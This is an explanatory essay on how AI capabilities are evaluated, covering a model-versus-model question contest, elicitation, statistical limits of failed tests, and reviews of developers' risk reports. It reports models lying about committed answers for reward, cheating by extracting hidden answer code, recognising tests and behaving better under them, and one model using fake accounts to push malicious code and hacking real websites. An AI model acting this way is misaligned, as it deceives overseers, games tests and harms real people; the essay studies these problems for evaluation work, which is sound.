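A question about a secret number or a pair of giant primes earns no reward, because sensible solvers recognize that they can't know the answer and report 0.5. One model did this when another asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is odd. The safeguard fails if some solvers are overconfident. If three solvers report 0.5 on a secret and the other two guess 0.95 and 0.05, the variance is 0.08, which is twice the reward for the hard but fair question in the last row.

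That last row also shows a weakness at the top of the scale. A proposer scores more with a problem that splits the panel in the middle than with one that singles out the best solver. Han and colleagues suggest choosing stronger solvers more often as the game goes on, so that proposers have to look for differences among the leaders.

The safeguard would also deny credit to a model that could settle a question none of the others could. The others would report 0.5, and the model would earn nothing, just as if it had asked about a secret number. A model far ahead of its rivals could therefore show its lead only on questions that some of them can also answer.

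Proposers can enlarge small differences between solvers by combining questions. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 unrelated statements and another is 90% sure of each. The first should report an 82% chance that all 20 are true, and the second a 12% chance. Han and colleagues accept this as a fair way to make a harder question, though it may reward patience and computing power as much as insight.

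### Scoring without the truth

Solvers lose points equal to the squared difference between their probability and the answer the proposer committed to, the same scoring rule described earlier for forecasts. A solver that always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 points per question. The committed answer counts as correct even when it is false, so no dispute can arise.

The solver's task is therefore to predict what the proposer committed to, which is the same as finding the truth only if the proposer is honest. In one trial, a model had asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no". Qwen 3.7-Max decided that this opponent was unpredictable and reported 0.5 from then on. Another opponent had committed to "yes" both when it asked whether the year was 2025 and when it asked whether it was 2026. Kimi K2.7 noticed the pattern and confidently predicted another "yes", regardless of the actual date.

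The team ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models from five providers, in two forms. In one, the proposer wrote a short Python program that returned 0 or 1, and in the other it asked a question in ordinary language. Each round, the team standardised the models' results as proposers and as solvers and averaged the two. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both forms, and GPT-4o mini came last. GPT-4o mini favoured the wrong answer 40% of the time while remaining confident, and its average loss of 0.39 was worse than if it had always reported 0.5.

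Running the programs showed whether proposers had lied about the output. Proposers committed to the true value 87% of the time, but false commitments earned 2.4 times the reward of honest ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, was the least honest. Claude Opus 4.8 was honest 97.5% of the time and placed lower than its benchmark scores would suggest. It also put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, a habit that an employer would want but that presumably helped its opponents solve them. Scoring solvers against the program's actual output would remove the reward for lying about it, but questions in ordinary language have no output to check.

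### Whether a high rating predicts anything else

SepaRank's ranking agreed closely with older tests, with a correlation of 0.94 with the models' average benchmark score. Its correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.95 for WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. In a version that let the models reason at length, the contest had a correlation of 0.95 with their general factor, the same as MMLU-Pro, an ordinary multiple-choice benchmark.

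These figures are encouraging for a contest in which nobody supplied any questions. But a correlation of 0.94 among 11 models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 0.98, and the interval for the GSM-Symbolic correlation runs from about zero to 0.9. The models also ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, which almost any sensible test would put in the right order, so much of the agreement may come from the gap in ability between old and new models. The agreement is weaker evidence that the contest can distinguish between the strongest models. In the ordinary-language games, many models with neighbouring scores were statistically indistinguishable.

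The questions were also within human ability. One model-written question was whether France shares a land border with Brazil. It does, through French Guiana, as anyone could check in an atlas. To keep costs down, the team ran the main games with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting and without tools, so stronger models might write harder questions with more reasoning and access to tools. So far, the evidence shows that the contest agrees with human-written tests where those tests still work. To find out whether it measures anything beyond them, researchers could check whether its winners later do better on problems whose answers nobody knew at the time of the contest, such as open conjectures or unpublished protein shapes.

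Epoch AI's tests of models on its own employees' work provide a check on the Capabilities Index. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch AI held the models to the standards it sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

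The index was still a good guide to which models would do best at the work. Fable 5.1 and Astra, which led the October test, were also the top two in Lee's figures. But Epoch AI could not have determined from any index value, however high, whether the best models would be good enough.

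## Why tests show what a system can do better than what it cannot

None of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee. One of them might still have met it with clearer instructions, better tools or more computing time. But if a model had met the standard, that one test would have been enough to show that it could.

A system can do a task if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so a single genuine success proves that it can. A failure shows only that the system didn't succeed under the conditions the tester tried, and the cause may be the prompt, the tools, the amount of computing power or a fault in the test. This difference matters most for safety, because a developer may want to show that a model can't do something dangerous.

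### How much elicitation can add

Elicitation means getting a system to show its full capability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It can raise scores by a little or a lot, even for the same model. More thinking raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 percentage points on the mathematical and symbolic tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, but by only 3 on the visual ones. A better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A tester who has seen only the lower score can't tell how much the next change will add. Faulty tests can mislead just as badly, as physicists found when they reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent failures.

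A developer may test a new model for a few weeks, while users have months to find better prompts and build better harnesses. Developers can help outside testers get better results sooner. For an evaluation in June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer restrictions.

### Successes that may not be genuine

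In that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR considers it cheating to exploit a bug in the test environment or use a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
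|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval then extends to more than five working years. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

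### What repeated failure can rule out

A tester can repeat a failed task to put a limit on how often the system would succeed under the same conditions. If its chance of success is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If the true success rate were higher than the bound, the chance of n failures in a row would be less than 5%.

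Three hundred failures in a row therefore still allow a success rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 successes in a million uses. A tester would need about three million failures in a row to bring the bound down to one in a million. METR usually gives a model about six attempts at each task. The approximation is poor for so few attempts, but under the exact formula, six failures in a row still allow a success rate as high as 39%.

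Some behaviour that worries developers is this rare. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. If each incident was a single run, that is about one run in 47,000. A tester who watched 10,000 such runs would have had an 81% chance of seeing no incident. Anthropic found the incidents only when it later reviewed its records, so a tester who notices no incident can't assume that none occurred.

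The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a tester tries 30 prompts ten times each, and every attempt fails. If success depends entirely on finding the right prompt, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/30, or 10%, instead of 1%. Even this bound applies only to prompts like those 30, and a person trying to misuse a model will look for the prompts most likely to work.

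### When a model recognises the test

Giving a model more attempts doesn't solve the problem if it behaves differently in tests. METR reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 could recognise when it was being tested, and a system that can do this might score below its ability. An AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming (*Progress Report*, 2025). This check depends on the written reasoning being a fair guide to what the model is doing.

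Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in the samples where it showed awareness of being evaluated. This is only a correlation. An unrealistic scenario might both reveal the test and give the model less reason to misbehave. By early 2026, however, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described AI systems as "typically aware when they are being tested" and added that they behave better at those times.

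Testers can count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, but a low count does not show that the model is poor at recognising tests. In tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview of the later Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Yet when the testers asked both models to distinguish the tests from records of ordinary use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better.

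The problem has continued in newer models. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, and METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

A dispute about Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access but not the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real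 developer into approving malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. Either would produce the same good result. The bad result is easier to interpret, because it shows that the model was capable of those actions, whether or not it recognised the test.

Similarly, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use might help, but METR doesn't know whether they are feasible.

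### How the upper bounds disappeared

Until recently, developers could often set these uncertainties aside because models' abilities were far below the level that would be dangerous. Many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, relied on tasks that no model could do. If a model failed at nearly every day-long programming project, it was very unlikely to be able to run a research programme by itself. Better elicitation might raise its score, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

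That gap has narrowed now that models pass most of the available tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's task suite in early 2026, so METR had few tasks left that could set an upper limit on the model's time horizon. Opus 4.6 also reached the top of the evaluations Anthropic had used to rule out its next level of dangerous capability. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. They were in a good position to judge, but outsiders can't check their reasoning, and their employer had an interest in the answer.

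In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but failed. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It could not base this judgment on the tasks alone, so it also relied on past trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

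The same thing has happened with hacking. Many of the older tests are narrow puzzles, such as a scripted break-in or a search for old bugs that weren't in the model's training data. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceed them. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 his team considered the tests "useless". Armadin has a commercial reason to advertise its agents' skill, but the general-purpose models' results are consistent with his account.

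US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Secrecy can keep the answers out of training data, but a secret test also needs tasks that models can't yet do.

Testers can write harder tasks, but each new set costs more and takes longer to prepare, so models may saturate it before it is finished. If progress continues at its current rate, tests from 2026 or earlier may no longer be able to rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. More money could delay this but not prevent it indefinitely. Once a system has a dangerous capability, no test can accurately reassure people that it doesn't, and a more accurate test will only show the capability more clearly.

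### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts in ways its makers would find unacceptable. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

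The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

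The argument that risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited becomes weaker with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Since then, testers have lost many of the tasks that could confirm such limits.

Anthropic's argument also depends on what its tests may have missed. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a goal without revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models recognise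 evaluations more often than it believes.

METR reached a similarly qualified conclusion about the risk that models could automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for this review, unlike for the October one. With better access, reviewers can correct a company's judgement in either direction, but they still don't have the missing tasks.

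### What could replace the missing bounds

Researchers can measure what people achieve with and without AI, instead of testing AI alone. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers and found that AI models from early 2025 slowed them down. Its later data suggest that newer models speed programmers up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or left out tasks on which they expected AI to save time. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer reflects how much work they get done.

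Leaving tasks out of a study can make it understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and doesn't help with the others, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, a saving of 37.5%. If the programmer leaves out three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see a fall from 28 hours to 22, or 21%. That figure is too low to be an upper bound on the saving.

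Trials can be more convincing for questions about misuse. To find out whether AI could guide untrained people through difficult biology, researchers could ask volunteers to make a relatively harmless virus under expert supervision, giving half of them AI and the other half only the internet. With 100 volunteers and $50,000 of equipment and materials each, the trial would cost $5 million, excluding pay. It might take three months, and developers would probably release better models in that time. Even if all 50 people with AI failed, the 95% upper bound on their success rate would be about 6%, which could still mean many successes if thousands of people tried.

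Extrapolating from earlier models takes much less work than running new tests. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days of access to run a few tests of its own. With so many benchmarks, a single faulty one matters little, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic, the model's developer.

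Trends also can't rule out a sudden jump. In Anthropic's report, an unreleased "Model 2" is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on an index of general capability, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train it in as many general skills. A forecast from the index alone would have missed much of the improvement in the ability that matters most for automating AI research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to bound risk confidently even a few months ahead.

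Testers can also set tests so far above the level of concern that models won't soon reach the top. METR (2026) has used eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR and Epoch AI also developed MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can already complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Testers can check a recreated program against the original, but most research has no existing answer to check against.

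Passing a test of this kind would be strong evidence that a model was dangerous, but failing one would provide little reassurance. If the danger begins with projects that take a person a month, a model that fails at a year-long project may still be dangerous. To rule that out, testers need to show that the model reliably fails tasks slightly below the danger level, even with good elicitation, and models are now starting to pass such tasks.
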